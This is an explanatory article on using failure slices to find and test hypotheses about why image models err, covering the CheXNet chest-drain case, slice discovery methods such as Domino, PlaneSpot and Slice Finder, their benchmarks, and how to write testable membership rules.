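# Using failure slices to form and test hypotheses about why a model makes errors

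## What a failure slice can and cannot tell you

A failure slice is a group of examples that share a recognisable property and on which a model has a clearly higher error rate than it does elsewhere. People who build or audit models look for these groups because an average hides them. For example, a detector with a good overall score may do badly on night-time photographs or on one kind of patient. A slice shows where a model fails but not why, although people are tempted to read it as an explanation. Finding the cause takes further work.

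A collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. The common treatment is a chest drain, a tube that is plainly visible on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a copy of CheXNet, a well-known detector whose training images came from a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the missed collapses had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the test images for drains, and the team scored collapses with and without drains separately by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly drawn collapsed lung above a randomly drawn image without one (0.5 is guessing). The overall AUC was 0.87, but it was 0.94 for collapses with a drain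 and 0.77 for those without. Because 80 per cent of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, treated patients dominated the average, which obscured the model's worse performance on untreated patients, for whom a missed collapse can be fatal.

*Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) closely reproduced the pattern with drain labels from a different source, and *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (Li, Dapamede and colleagues, 2025) found it again in eight large pretrained image models. The second study tested only small collapses, using a simple classifier on top of each model's fixed features. One model found 97 per cent of the cases when a tube was in the image, but none of the eight did better than guessing when there was no tube. Further training only partly fixed this.

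### Slices, gaps and coherence

A *slice* is a subset of the data whose members share a property, such as "stop signs in snow" or "collapsed lungs without a drain". Subgroup, subpopulation and stratum mean much the same, as Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* points out. Most slices are harmless. What makes one a failure slice is its *error gap*, the error rate inside it minus the error rate outside it. With *a* errors among *n* examples inside, and *b* errors among *m* examples outside,

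error gap = 100 × (*a*/*n* − *b*/*m*) percentage points.

Suppose a detector misses 30 of 100 stop signs photographed in snow (30%) and 90 of 900 others (10%). The error gap is 20 percentage points.

Papers differ in what they compare a slice with when measuring its performance gap. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) compares examples inside the slice with those outside it and requires the difference to exceed a threshold that suits the application. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) compares the slice with the whole class it belongs to, and *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) uses the whole population. Comparing a slice with a whole that contains it makes the gap smaller, because the slice's own errors count towards the whole's error rate. If the slice makes up a share *p* of its class, the gap against the class is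 (1 − *p*) times the gap against the rest of the class. For the snowy stop signs, this gives a gap of 18 points instead of 20, but for a slice that makes up 80 per cent of its class, the gap shrinks to a fifth of its size.

*Coherence* is the degree to which the members of a slice fit one description that a person understands. A *slice discovery method* is an algorithm that searches labelled data for failure slices without being told the groups in advance. Eyuboglu and colleagues want the slices it finds to be coherent and have a high error rate. Such methods typically group similar examples and return the groups with many errors.

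A coherent group is easy to describe, but the model may not do worse on other images that fit the description. Johnson and colleagues asked people to describe groups returned by two slice discovery methods, then tested the model on new images that fitted each description. The number of original images that fitted the description made no significant difference to whether the model did worse on the new ones. This can happen because a method that selects for errors can return the snowy stop signs that the model missed and leave out the many that it got right. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) therefore treats slice discovery as a source of hypotheses, and to validate one it looks for the complete slice, which is every example that fits the description.

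### Location, feature and cause

Someone looking at the missed collapses could make any of three claims about them, and in practice people move from one to the next without noticing.

"The model misses more collapsed lungs among patients without a drain" is a *location claim*. It covers every input that fits the description, including those nobody has collected yet, but it does not explain the errors. New images that fit the description refute it if the model's error rate on them is no higher than on other images. Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, ran this test on a commercial detector trained to recognise 124 findings. They counted a difference of more than 0.05 in AUC as clinically significant. On 2,557 X-ray studies, the detector's AUC for patients without a drain was less than 0.05 below its overall AUC,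 if it was lower at all. The result needs confirming elsewhere, because the test images came from the same population as the training images and the corresponding author lists the company's address. But it does not contradict the finding about CheXNet, because a location claim holds for one model on one population, and a second model may not share the first one's fault.

A *feature claim* goes further: the missing drain itself, not something that accompanies it, distinguishes the errors. Perhaps doctors leave small collapses undrained, and small collapses are harder to see. Size would then be a *confounder*, a property that accompanies the named feature and could account for the errors instead. If so, the gap between drained and undrained collapses should vanish when one compares collapses of equal size. That result would refute the feature claim but not the location claim. *Pneumothorax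 detection in chest radiographs* (Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues, 2021) made this comparison and found that drains strongly biased CheXNet at every size. Size was also a less likely explanation than it seemed, since about three quarters of the one-sided collapses in each of the study's size groups had a drain.

A *causal claim* predicts what would happen after a change. For example, the claim that drains cause the model's errors predicts that the errors will change if someone erases the drain from the image, or retrains the model on data in which drains are no longer correlated with collapsed lungs. If someone makes the change and the errors stay the same, the claim is false.

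Knowing which subset a model does badly on does little to explain why. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in a longer paper of the same title, list four suspected reasons: the subset is rare, its labels are unreliable, its distinguishing features are subtle, or it lacks some feature that usually accompanies the right answer elsewhere. All four produce a group with a high error rate, but they call for different repairs. Collecting more images helps if the subset is rare, but does little if its labels are bad and the new ones come from the same source. The chest drain is an example of the last reason. It is a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the model should be detecting.

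A slice can also correctly show where a model fails while the proposed cause is wrong. Chest X-ray models often perform better for one sex than for the other, and earlier researchers suspected breast tissue, which leaves the lung behind it underexposed. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, confirmed the gap. On images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), their models detected collapsed lungs better in men even when every training image came from a woman. The gap remained after they cropped off the lower two fifths of each image, which removes the breasts. On a second dataset, CheXpert, the models performed better for women, a reversal that a fixed anatomical difference could hardly explain. Cropping also removes part of the lungs, so the experiment does not perfectly isolate the effect of breast tissue, but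 together with the reversal it makes the breast-tissue explanation unlikely.

Chest drains, a familiar source of error, were the likelier cause of the difference in model performance between men and women. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) equalised the share of men and women with drains in the CheXpert test images, and the difference was no longer significant.

### What makes a hypothesis testable

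Johnson and colleagues give the typical hypothesis that a model fails to identify "stop signs in snowy environments". Someone who proposed this could defend it against almost any result, because it leaves open what counts as snowy, how much worse the model must do on such images, and compared with what.

The first step is to write a *membership rule*, which decides whether an example belongs to the slice without using the model's answer. For example, the rule could be "Snow lies on the ground or on the sign." Without a rule, a checker who knows which signs the model missed will tend to notice snow in those pictures and overlook a snowy verge in the others.

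A hypothesis also needs a direction and a size. In a large enough dataset, almost any two groups differ by some statistically detectable amount, so a prediction of "worse" alone is too easy to satisfy. Johnson and colleagues called a hypothesis correct only if accuracy on the group fell more than 20 points below accuracy on the class. The right threshold depends on the use, and a hospital might well find a two-point drop intolerable. For a fair test, somebody has to choose the threshold before seeing the result.

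A model's measured performance on a slice also depends on the comparison group. Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues (2022), in *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, ran CheXNet on 6,258 X-rays of patients lying on their backs. Comparing collapsed lungs without a tube to normal controls with one gave an AUC between 0.48 and 0.59, depending on the size of the collapse, which is close to guessing. Comparing collapsed lungs with a tube to controls without one gave an AUC between 0.80 and 0.88. The model and the hospital were the same both times. Whether a claim such as "the model does poorly on untreated collapses" is true therefore depends on the comparison images, so the claim needs to specify them.

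Last, the author writes down a result that would count against the hypothesis. For the stop signs, the hypothesis might be that among dash-camera photographs of stop signs, the miss rate is at least 10 percentage points higher when there is snow on the ground or the sign than when there is none. If the confidence interval for the error gap is entirely below 10 points, the hypothesis is wrong. If the interval includes 10, the test was too small to decide, and the author should collect more photographs with snow.

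All this requires two separate datasets. The *discovery set* is used to find and word a hypothesis, and the *holdout set* is used only to test it. An experiment by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues shows why one set cannot do both jobs. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 20 broad classes, each made up of five narrower ones, and measured how much accuracy varied among the narrow classes. Then they shuffled the narrow labels at random within each broad class and measured again. The variance fell by 66 per cent on average, so most of the original spread was real. But the random groups still showed about a third as much variance, and a search for the worst group will pick up that kind of noise. The training data cannot stand in for either set because, according to *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, deep models fit their training examples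 so closely that the few remaining mistakes reveal little about mistakes on new inputs.

### From hidden stratification to automated search

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) reports that the standard way to look for systematic failures in medicine is still to divide the data by recorded attributes such as sex or age. This method can't divide the data by attributes nobody recorded. In papers from 2019 and 2020, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues named the remaining problem *hidden stratification*, where a labelled class contains unrecognised subsets that affect how a model trains, how well it seems to perform and what happens to patients.

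They tried three ways of finding the subsets. In schema completion, an expert lists the subclasses beforehand and labels them in the test data. This showed that a hip-fracture detector that found 98.1 per cent of fractures overall found only 90.0 per cent of subtle ones. The method can only reveal weaknesses on subclasses the expert thought to list. In error auditing, somebody reads through the mistakes and looks for regularities. This revealed the problem with chest drains, but it depends on the person noticing the pattern.

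For the third method, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues applied *k*-means, a basic clustering algorithm, to the model's internal representation of the collapsed lungs, and picked out one cluster with many errors and one with few. Drains appeared in 17 per cent of the high-error cluster and 84 per cent of the low-error one, so the algorithm roughly recovered the pattern the radiologist had seen. The same procedure recovered almost nothing on a collection of bone X-rays. Images showing surgical hardware, which the model handled unusually well, made up 29 per cent of the high-error cluster and 26 per cent of the low-error one. Even for the collapsed lungs, the label "patients without drains" would be wrong for about one in six images in the high-error cluster.

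The 2020 paper also includes a small experiment that supports a causal claim. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues removed three quarters of the dolphin pictures from the CIFAR-100 training data and trained again. Accuracy on dolphins dropped from 78 to 64 per cent, while accuracy on marine mammals as a whole dropped only from 69 to 65. Because the experimenters had imposed the scarcity themselves, they could observe its effect. The audit that found the chest drain problem involved no such intervention.

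Later researchers made algorithmic slice discovery a field of its own, with *Domino* among its best-known methods, and recent work has begun to combine searching for slices with testing hypotheses. *GH-ESD* (2025) starts from stated hypotheses, scores how strongly each image region satisfies one, and looks for error that rises with the score. Clustering can miss the cause of errors, and more data may not fix this. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes* observes that training pushes a network to ignore variation irrelevant to its task, so the network's internal representation may hold little trace of the scanner setting or image artefact that causes its errors.

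### The order of work

The investigator first searches the discovery set for groups where errors gather, then writes a description of one such group with a membership rule, a predicted gap, a comparison group and a result that would refute it. The investigator then uses the holdout set to decide the location claim. If the claim survives, the investigator lists the properties that accompany the named feature and checks whether the gap persists when they are held equal, which provides evidence about the feature claim. Editing inputs or retraining the model to settle the cause is worth the effort only after these checks. The order is the same when a language model writes the descriptions and runs the checks.

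Some purposes require only part of the sequence. A hospital that has confirmed the location claim about chest drains knows enough to avoid using the detector on untreated patients, but it would need to learn more to know how to retrain it.

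## How slices are found and what each method builds into them

Most slice discovery methods for images work in four steps. They *embed* each image, turning it into a list of numbers so that similar images get similar lists. Then they shorten the lists, cluster the images, and rank the clusters by how badly the model does on them. A person then looks at the top few clusters and tries to say what the images in each have in common.

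In a worked example from *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues test how well ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, identifies cars in 50,000 photographs. It gets 155 wrong. Reading through these mistakes for a pattern is slow, and several are cars that the dataset mislabels. The slice discovery method Domino returns groups of car interiors, off-road cars, vintage trucks, racing cars and police vehicles, plus one group whose images seem to have nothing in common. The group of interiors has only 15 images, mostly of cars that the model missed or recognised with low confidence.

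A reasonable hypothesis from this result is that the model misses cars photographed from the inside, but choosing a different embedding, number of clusters or ranking score would have produced different groups.

### What counts as similar

The embedding can come from the audited model itself or from an outside model. Domino uses CLIP, a network trained on 400 million image-caption pairs, which places images and text in the same space. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduced PlaneSpot, which uses the audited model's last layer before the output.

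Eyuboglu and colleagues compared embeddings while keeping the clustering method the same. They planted failure slices in natural-image models and checked how many of the ten most typical members of the best-matching group belonged to the planted slice. CLIP beat the audited model's own embedding by nearly 15 percentage points. CLIP's training on captions may not be the reason, since BiT, a large network trained only on images, did as well on these models. The advantage was much smaller when the planted slice came from a shortcut. A model that uses eyeglasses to detect neckties has to represent eyeglasses, so its own embedding will tend to separate faces with and without them.

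On artificial images of coloured shapes, by contrast, Domino did better with the audited model's embedding than with CLIP. When Plumb and colleagues made that swap and changed nothing else, the share of planted slices Domino found rose from 64 to 80 per cent. They suspect that CLIP is better at photographs, which resemble its training data, than at drawings of squares and circles.

The choice of embedding affects which hypotheses an investigator is likely to propose. Groups in CLIP's space tend to share something that people mention in captions, so they are easy to name, but the audited model may not use that property. An investigator who suspects a shortcut would naturally use the model's own space, where groups share something the model computes, though it may have no everyday name. In either space, the shared property may be unrelated to the errors.

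Specialised images need a specialised embedding. For chest X-rays, Eyuboglu and colleagues trained embeddings on scans paired with radiologists' reports. This approach assumes that the reports mention the properties that might matter, but they may not mention something like a scanner setting.

Methods then shorten the lists, which can run to hundreds of numbers. Mainly to save time, Domino reduces long embeddings to 128 dimensions by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. PlaneSpot uses scvis, a tool that biologists use to tell cell types apart, to reduce them to two. On 50 synthetic test cases, PlaneSpot found about 85 per cent of the planted slices with two or four dimensions but only 53 per cent with sixteen. When principal component analysis replaced scvis, it found 70 per cent with two dimensions.

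A two-dimensional map is also useful because people can inspect it by eye. Plumb and colleagues did this for a model that recognises baseball gloves but does badly when people hold them away from a baseball field. The model's confidence fell gradually towards the part of the map containing those images, so any boundary a clustering algorithm drew there would be partly arbitrary.

### The weight on errors

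Ordinary clustering ignores the model's errors. One could append each example's loss, which measures how wrong the model was, to its embedding, but Eyuboglu and colleagues found that this often fails, probably because the other dimensions outweigh the loss. Domino instead builds the errors into the clustering.

It assumes that every example belongs to one of several hidden clusters. Each cluster has its own bell-shaped distribution of embeddings, its own frequencies of true labels and its own frequencies of predictions, and these three are independent once the cluster is known. The algorithm looks for the clusters that make the data most probable, by maximising

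ℓ = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

*i* runs over the examples and *j* over the clusters, *Sⱼ* is membership in cluster *j*, *z* is the embedding, *y* is the true label and *ŷ* is the model's prediction. The exponent γ sets the weight of labels and predictions relative to visual similarity. At γ = 1 this is an ordinary mixture model. The paper uses γ = 10, and the car example uses γ = 40. The search also starts from clusters in which nearly all the examples share one combination of label and prediction, such as images labeled "car" that the model predicted were not cars. The resulting groups therefore tend to contain a single type of error.

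Suppose two clusters of stop signs are equally common, and the detector misses 90 per cent of the signs in the first and 10 per cent in the second. If the detector gets a particular sign right, its prediction favours the second cluster by 9 to 1. Setting the weight γ to 10 raises those odds to 9¹⁰ to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1. The embedding has many dimensions and can still outweigh this, but the weight makes a correctly recognised sign much less likely to be placed in the first cluster, even if the picture is full of snow. The error rate in that cluster is then a poor estimate of the error rate on snowy stop signs.

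Eyuboglu and colleagues advise users to lower Domino's γ if the slices look incoherent and to raise it if the model does not underperform on them. In 20 synthetic cases that Plumb and colleagues set aside for tuning, Domino found 48 per cent of the planted slices at γ = 5, 72 per cent at 10 and 60 per cent at 20. With a real model, nobody knows the true slices, so users have to tune γ by eye. If they adjust it until the slices make sense, the discovery set has already shaped their hypothesis.

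PlaneSpot uses a lighter touch. It handles one class at a time and describes each image by three numbers,

R = [*u*, *v*, *w* · *c*]

where *u* and *v* are the image's coordinates on the two-dimensional map, scaled to run from 0 to 1, *c* is the model's confidence in the correct class, and *w* is a weight. Plumb and colleagues set *w* to 0.025, so that confidence spans only a fortieth of the range of either coordinate. It still mattered a great deal. On the tuning cases, PlaneSpot found 95 per cent of the planted slices with this weight and 57 per cent with none.

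Both methods use the model's answer to assign each example to a group, so their clusters don't provide a membership rule and the investigator has to write one.

### How many groups, and how large

Domino's users choose the number of clusters. The paper fits 25 and keeps the ones with the most concentrated mistakes, while the car example fits 60 and keeps 10. PlaneSpot chooses the number by the Bayesian information criterion,

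BIC = *p* ln *n* − 2 ln *L*

where *p* is the number of parameters, *n* the number of examples and *L* the likelihood of the data under the fitted clusters. Lower is better, so an extra cluster has to improve the fit by enough to pay for its parameters. This spares the user a guess, but a good statistical fit does not guarantee that each cluster matches one description.

With too few clusters, separate problems end up in one group. Plumb and colleagues found that 57 per cent of the images in the planted slices PlaneSpot missed, and 36 per cent in those Domino missed, were in groups that merged several planted slices. In 8 of the 10 cases where PlaneSpot merged the most, a person could see the slices as separate patches on the map, so the embedding was usually not the cause. An investigator who receives a merged group will look for one property that covers two unrelated faults, and may settle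 on something vague that explains neither.

A method can also make the opposite mistake and return a group that is too narrow. In one of Domino's published examples, the planted slice was people wearing glasses, but Domino returned images of men wearing glasses. Plumb and colleagues point out that a reader could conclude that the model has a gender bias when the fault involves glasses. They therefore let several returned groups count together as finding one slice, reasoning that a person who sees "zebras with people" and "zebras without people" can work out that the problem is zebras.

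*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) takes another approach and fixes the size of the slice. Its algorithm, MCSD, links each image to its ten nearest neighbours in an embedding such as CLIP's. The *manifold compactness* of a slice is the average number of those ten neighbours that are also in the slice:

MC(S) = (1/|S|) Σ *qᵢⱼ*, summed over all pairs *i*, *j* in S

with *qᵢⱼ* equal to 1 if *j* is among the nearest neighbours of *i* and 0 otherwise. MCSD then gives each example a weight *wᵢ* between 0 and 1 and maximises

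Σᵢ *wᵢ lᵢ* + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ *wᵢ wⱼ qᵢⱼ*, subject to Σᵢ *wᵢ* ≤ α*n*

where *lᵢ* is the model's loss on example *i*, λ sets the value of compactness relative to loss, and α is the largest share of the data that the slice may take up. The examples with the highest weights form the slice. To find a second one, the user removes the first and runs the algorithm again. Because it needs only a loss, it also works for tasks other than classification. On a pedestrian detector for driving scenes, the sampled images from its slice were all taken at night.

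The paper also reports how accuracy within a slice changes with α, using a hair-colour classifier on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity portraits. The classifier was right on 76 per cent of all blond people. Its accuracy was 19 per cent in a slice limited to 1 per cent of the data, 34 per cent when the limit was 5 per cent, and 68 per cent when it was 30 per cent. The model and photographs were the same throughout, so the apparent severity of the failure depended heavily on the user's choice of α. A hypothesis about blond men, who seemed to make up the 5 per cent slice, therefore needs a predicted accuracy gap that doesn't come from the slice.

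Compactness is a reasonable but imperfect stand-in for coherence. It rose every time the researchers moved from a broad category of portraits to a narrower one inside it, whereas variance, a simpler measure of spread, sometimes rose when it should have fallen. But compactness measures closeness in an embedding, and images can be close for reasons that nobody can put into words.

### What comes to the top of the list

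People tend to look at the first few groups, so the ranking score strongly affects which hypotheses they consider. Domino ranks clusters by how much the frequencies of predictions differ from those of true labels. This works when a cluster contains one type of error. In a cluster that is half cars and half other things, a model that got every image wrong would still predict "car" for half of them, so the score would be zero. Starting each cluster from a single combination of label and prediction makes such a mixture less likely.

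PlaneSpot ranks clusters by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors. A cluster of ten images that the model gets all wrong scores 1 × 10 = 10, while a cluster of 100 images with 40 errors scores 0.4 × 40 = 16 and ranks higher. This favours faults that affect many inputs. A rare but total failure can rank lower, even though it might be easier to explain and might matter more in a hospital.

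### Searching over named attributes

When the data have recorded attributes, one can skip the embedding and search through descriptions directly. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) did this in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* with Slice Finder, which defines a slice by a combination of conditions such as "country = Germany and gender = male". These conditions also determine which examples belong to the slice. Chung and colleagues argue that clusters are harder to interpret, since the examples in one cluster can still differ widely on most of their features.

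Slice Finder begins with slices that have a single condition. It compares the model's average loss on each slice with its average loss on all the other data, and computes an effect size,

φ = √2 · (ψ(S) − ψ(S′)) / √(σ²(S) + σ²(S′))

where ψ is the average loss, σ² its variance, S the slice and S′ everything outside it. An effect size of 1 means that the two differ by about one standard deviation. Slices above a threshold that the user sets go on to a significance test. The search then adds a second condition to the slices that did not qualify, then a third, and stops once it has found as many as the user asked for.

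On US census data, a model that predicts whether somebody earns more than $50,000 had an average loss of 0.35. The average loss was 0.56 for the 400 or so people with doctorates (effect size 0.33) and 0.41 for the 20,000 men (effect size 0.28). Slice Finder would list the men first because it ranks larger slices higher when they have the same number of conditions.

Testing so many slices produces false alarms. With eight tests at the usual 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34 per cent, and a search may run thousands of tests. Slice Finder controls this with α-investing, which starts with an allowance for error, uses some of it on tests and adds to it after each discovery. The methods that cluster embeddings have no comparable step in their basic design.

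Slice Finder searches shorter rules first. Once "snow" qualifies as a problem, it does not examine "snow at night", because the shorter rule already covers it. Short rules are easier to read and test. But if the model fails only on snowy nights, and these are common enough to make the whole snow slice qualify, the investigator will end up with a rule that is too broad.

SliceLine, a later tool, searches combinations in a similar way but ranks them by a single score. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, give it as

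score = α · (*e*(S) − *e*(D)) / *e*(D) − (1 − α) · (|D| − |S|) / |S|

where *e* is the error rate, D is the whole dataset and α is now a weight between error and size, 0.95 by default. The comparison is with the whole dataset, slice included. Suppose the model errs on 10 per cent of all examples. A slice with 5 per cent of the data and a 30 per cent error rate scores 1.9 − 0.95 = 0.95. A slice with 1 per cent of the data and a 50 per cent error rate scores 3.8 − 4.95 = −1.15, well below it, even though the model does much worse there. As with PlaneSpot, small and severe failures lose out.

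Photographs rarely come with a table of attributes, so Gannamaneni and colleagues had CLIP fill one in. They listed properties in advance, for example whether a person wears a hat, had CLIP label every image for each property, and ran SliceLine on the result. The labels contain mistakes. On pedestrians in street and railway scenes, a check of 60 images per label found that between 42 and 99 per cent were right, depending on the property and dataset. Wrong labels mix people without hats into the hat slice and usually make a real gap look smaller. The team corrects for this with

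*e*(hat) = (*e*₁ *q*₀ − *e*₀ (1 − *q*₁)) / (*q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1)

where *e*₁ and *e*₀ are the model's error rates on images that CLIP labels "hat" and "no hat", and *q*₁ and *q*₀ are the shares of those labels that are correct. When *q*₁ + *q*₀ is close to 1, the labels carry almost no information and the method discards the slice. The formula also assumes that the audited model errs equally often on hats that CLIP recognised and hats that it overlooked, which the team found is not always so.

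They tried it on a classifier that should have recognised a person in every CelebA portrait and did so in 94 per cent of them. When it failed, it often predicted "artifact", and the weak slices all involved hats. For women in hats, the error rate was 38 per cent by CLIP's labels, 61 per cent after correction and 69 per cent by the dataset's labels. The correction can also overshoot, as it did for beardless people in hats, where it gave an error rate of 69 per cent compared with 51 per cent by the dataset's labels.

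An attribute search, like schema completion, finds only what somebody thought to list. Clustering does not have this limit, which is its main appeal for anyone who does not yet know what to suspect.

### Benchmarks with planted slices

Scoring a slice discovery method requires knowing which slices it should find. Eyuboglu and colleagues created known slices by manipulating training data so that a model would do badly on a chosen group, and they kept the model if its accuracy on that group was at least 10 points lower than elsewhere. In one example, they selected portraits so that neckties and eyeglasses tended to appear together, then trained a necktie detector. The detector correctly rejected 99 per cent of people without neckties overall, but only about half of those who wore glasses. The slice discovery method Domino recovered this slice, and the slice's ten most typical images all showed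 someone with glasses and no tie.

Domino was tested on 1,235 settings, each with a planted slice. Of these, 984 used natural images, 221 used chest X-rays and 30 used recordings of brain activity. Domino identified the planted slice in 36 per cent of settings, and no earlier method identified it in more than 23 per cent. To name a slice, Domino subtracts the average embedding of the class from that of the slice and picks the closest phrase from a list of thousands. The top phrase was the slice's exact name or a synonym in about 35 per cent of the natural-image settings. That is far above chance, but many of the planted slices were ordinary categories that a single noun can name, and a real failure such as "collapsed lungs without a drain" is harder to express.

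These scores date from 2022 and are now out of date. They are also uncertain, because a model may have other weak slices that nobody planted, and the scores don't count those when a method finds them. Where the planted fault was a shortcut, simply sorting the natural images by true label and prediction did better than Domino's mixture model.

Plumb and colleagues designed SpotCheck to remove the first problem. It generates pictures of coloured shapes and trains a model to detect whether a square is present. It deliberately mislabels one to three planted slices, each a kind of picture defined by five to seven features. The models were about 99 per cent accurate outside those slices and almost always wrong inside them, so all the faults were known. A returned group counts as belonging to a planted slice if at least 80 per cent of the group's images come from that slice. The slice counts as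 found if the groups belonging to it together cover at least 80 per cent of its images. The *discovery rate* is the share of planted slices found. The *false discovery rate* is the share of returned groups that belong to no planted slice.

The table gives the averages over 100 of these configurations and the results of two later comparisons. Spotlight searches an embedding for a region where the loss is high, and Barlow splits an embedding with a decision tree. The third column covers 65 models trained on COCO, a set of everyday photographs, and uses a looser threshold of 50 per cent. The last column gives the share of the ten most typical images that belonged to the planted slice, as a range over the kinds of fault planted. It comes from the manifold compactness paper, which reran several methods on 886 of the settings behind Domino's benchmark.

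| Method | SpotCheck: discovery rate | SpotCheck: false discovery rate | COCO: discovery rate | Domino's settings: top ten correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% | 18–29% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% | 29–43% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% | 36–53% |
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% | not tested |
| MCSD | not tested | not tested | not tested | 47–61% |

The SpotCheck and COCO figures are also old, from 2022 and 2023. The more lasting result is that the methods' ranking changes with the test. PlaneSpot came first on the synthetic shapes and last on Domino's settings. Several differences between the tests could explain this. SpotCheck often plants more than one slice and requires a method to recover most of each, whereas the other score uses only ten images. The 2025 rerun also gave every method CLIP embeddings, although PlaneSpot is designed to use the audited model's own. Each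 paper's own method also came out on top in its own comparison, so all of the comparisons call for some caution. On COCO, PlaneSpot leads Domino by ten points, but each figure has a standard error of five, so the lead is only suggestive.

Every method did worse on photographs than on shapes, and worse when a model had several faults, as real models probably do. A list of discovered slices is therefore likely to be incomplete, and a short list is not evidence that the model has few weaknesses.

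### A slice with most of the mistakes in it

The hat experiment also directly compared clusters with named attributes. Gannamaneni and colleagues ran Domino, Spotlight and a third method, SVM FD, on the same classifier and examined the top slice from each. Domino located errors well. The classifier failed on 62 per cent of the 11,726 images in its top slice, compared with under 6 per cent of all portraits. But the slice held 64 per cent of the dataset's false negatives (portraits in which the classifier detected no person), compared with 33 per cent for Spotlight's top slice and 24 per cent for SVM FD's.

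One property is unlikely to explain nearly two thirds of a model's mistakes, and Gannamaneni and colleagues conclude that the slice is too broad to act on. It doesn't show which photographs to collect for retraining. Domino's descriptions were too generic to help, and the team struggled to say what set the slice apart when they compared sample images from it with the rest of the data. A heavy weight on labels and predictions would encourage such broad slices, because it groups missed portraits together even when they look quite different.

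The team also measured how much each top slice overlapped with the five worst slices that SliceLine found using the dataset's own labels. They divided the number of images in both slices by the number in at least one, so identical slices score 1. Domino scored between 0.13 and 0.24, Spotlight about 0.32 and SVM FD between 0.11 and 0.16. This comparison favours the attribute search, since a slice that reflects a real weakness outside the nine listed properties would score low too. The scores also come from only one classifier and one set of portraits. The 64 per cent figure does not depend on the nine properties, and it is the stronger evidence that a group can have a very high error rate and still give an investigator little basis for a hypothesis.

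## Turning a group of examples into a falsifiable statement

A slice discovery method returns a group of images, and someone must then decide what to claim about it. The first description that comes to mind is often too vague to test, and people get attached to it. *The Keyhole Effect* (2026), a paper about data analysis through chat interfaces, argues that people who set out to test a hypothesis often end up protecting it by asking for details that support it. The paper suggests keeping competing hypotheses in view, which makes it easier to prove one of them wrong. Starting with several candidate features and trying to eliminate them therefore makes sense.

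### From "odd backgrounds" to a membership rule

Suppose a method returns 20 photographs of tennis rackets, and the detector under test missed the rackets in most of them. Somebody labels the group "odd backgrounds". Like "snowy environments", this label is too vague to determine which photographs it covers.

The first step is to compare these photographs with 20 in which the detector found the racket, since a feature that is equally common in both sets does little to distinguish errors from successes. This is also the time to check the labels. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes an engineer who examined a car detector's apparent mistakes at airports and noticed that it had detected cars the labeller had missed.

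Next, the investigator lists features that might set the group apart and counts each one in both sets. In this invented example, the counts might be:

| Feature | Group from the method (of 20) | Recognised rackets (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| No person in the photograph | 16 | 3 |
| Indoors | 13 | 4 |
| No tennis court in view | 17 | 6 |
| Racket partly outside the frame | 7 | 8 |

The racket's position in the frame is no longer a possible explanation. The other three features still are, and they often occur together, since a racket lying on a sofa usually has all three. The counts are a poor measure of the size of any gap, because the method picked the group for its errors.

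The investigator then writes each remaining feature as a membership rule. "No person" becomes "No part of any person is visible, not even a hand." "Indoors" becomes "The racket is inside a building; an indoor court counts." Looking at some borderline photographs helps to find gaps in a rule, which are best filled before anyone counts errors. Johnson and colleagues wrote rules like these for their user study. For "people feeding a giraffe", a photograph had to include at least one person, and either the person had to be holding food or the giraffe had to have some in its mouth.

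Their instructions to participants also give examples of bad descriptions. "Small tennis rackets" is ambiguous, so they suggest "tennis rackets designed for children" instead. That may change the hypothesis, because someone who meant that the racket looks small in the picture would need a different rule, such as "the racket takes up less than 2 per cent of the photograph". Descriptions with similar meanings can also cover different photographs. A photograph of a child sitting beside broccoli without eating it fits "broccoli and small children" but not "children eating broccoli".

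The instructions also rule out joining two groups with "or". In a pilot study, participants had written descriptions such as "silhouetted giraffe OR giraffe with striped animal". Such a description may be accurate if the method has merged two faults, but it is better to test the two halves separately. Otherwise, a large gap for silhouettes could hide the fact that there is no gap for giraffes with striped animals.

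When a feature comes in degrees, any cut-off is partly arbitrary. The investigator can instead predict, as *GH-ESD* does, that errors become steadily more common as the feature gets stronger. This is easier to refute than a predicted difference between two groups, because an error rate that rises and then falls would count against it.

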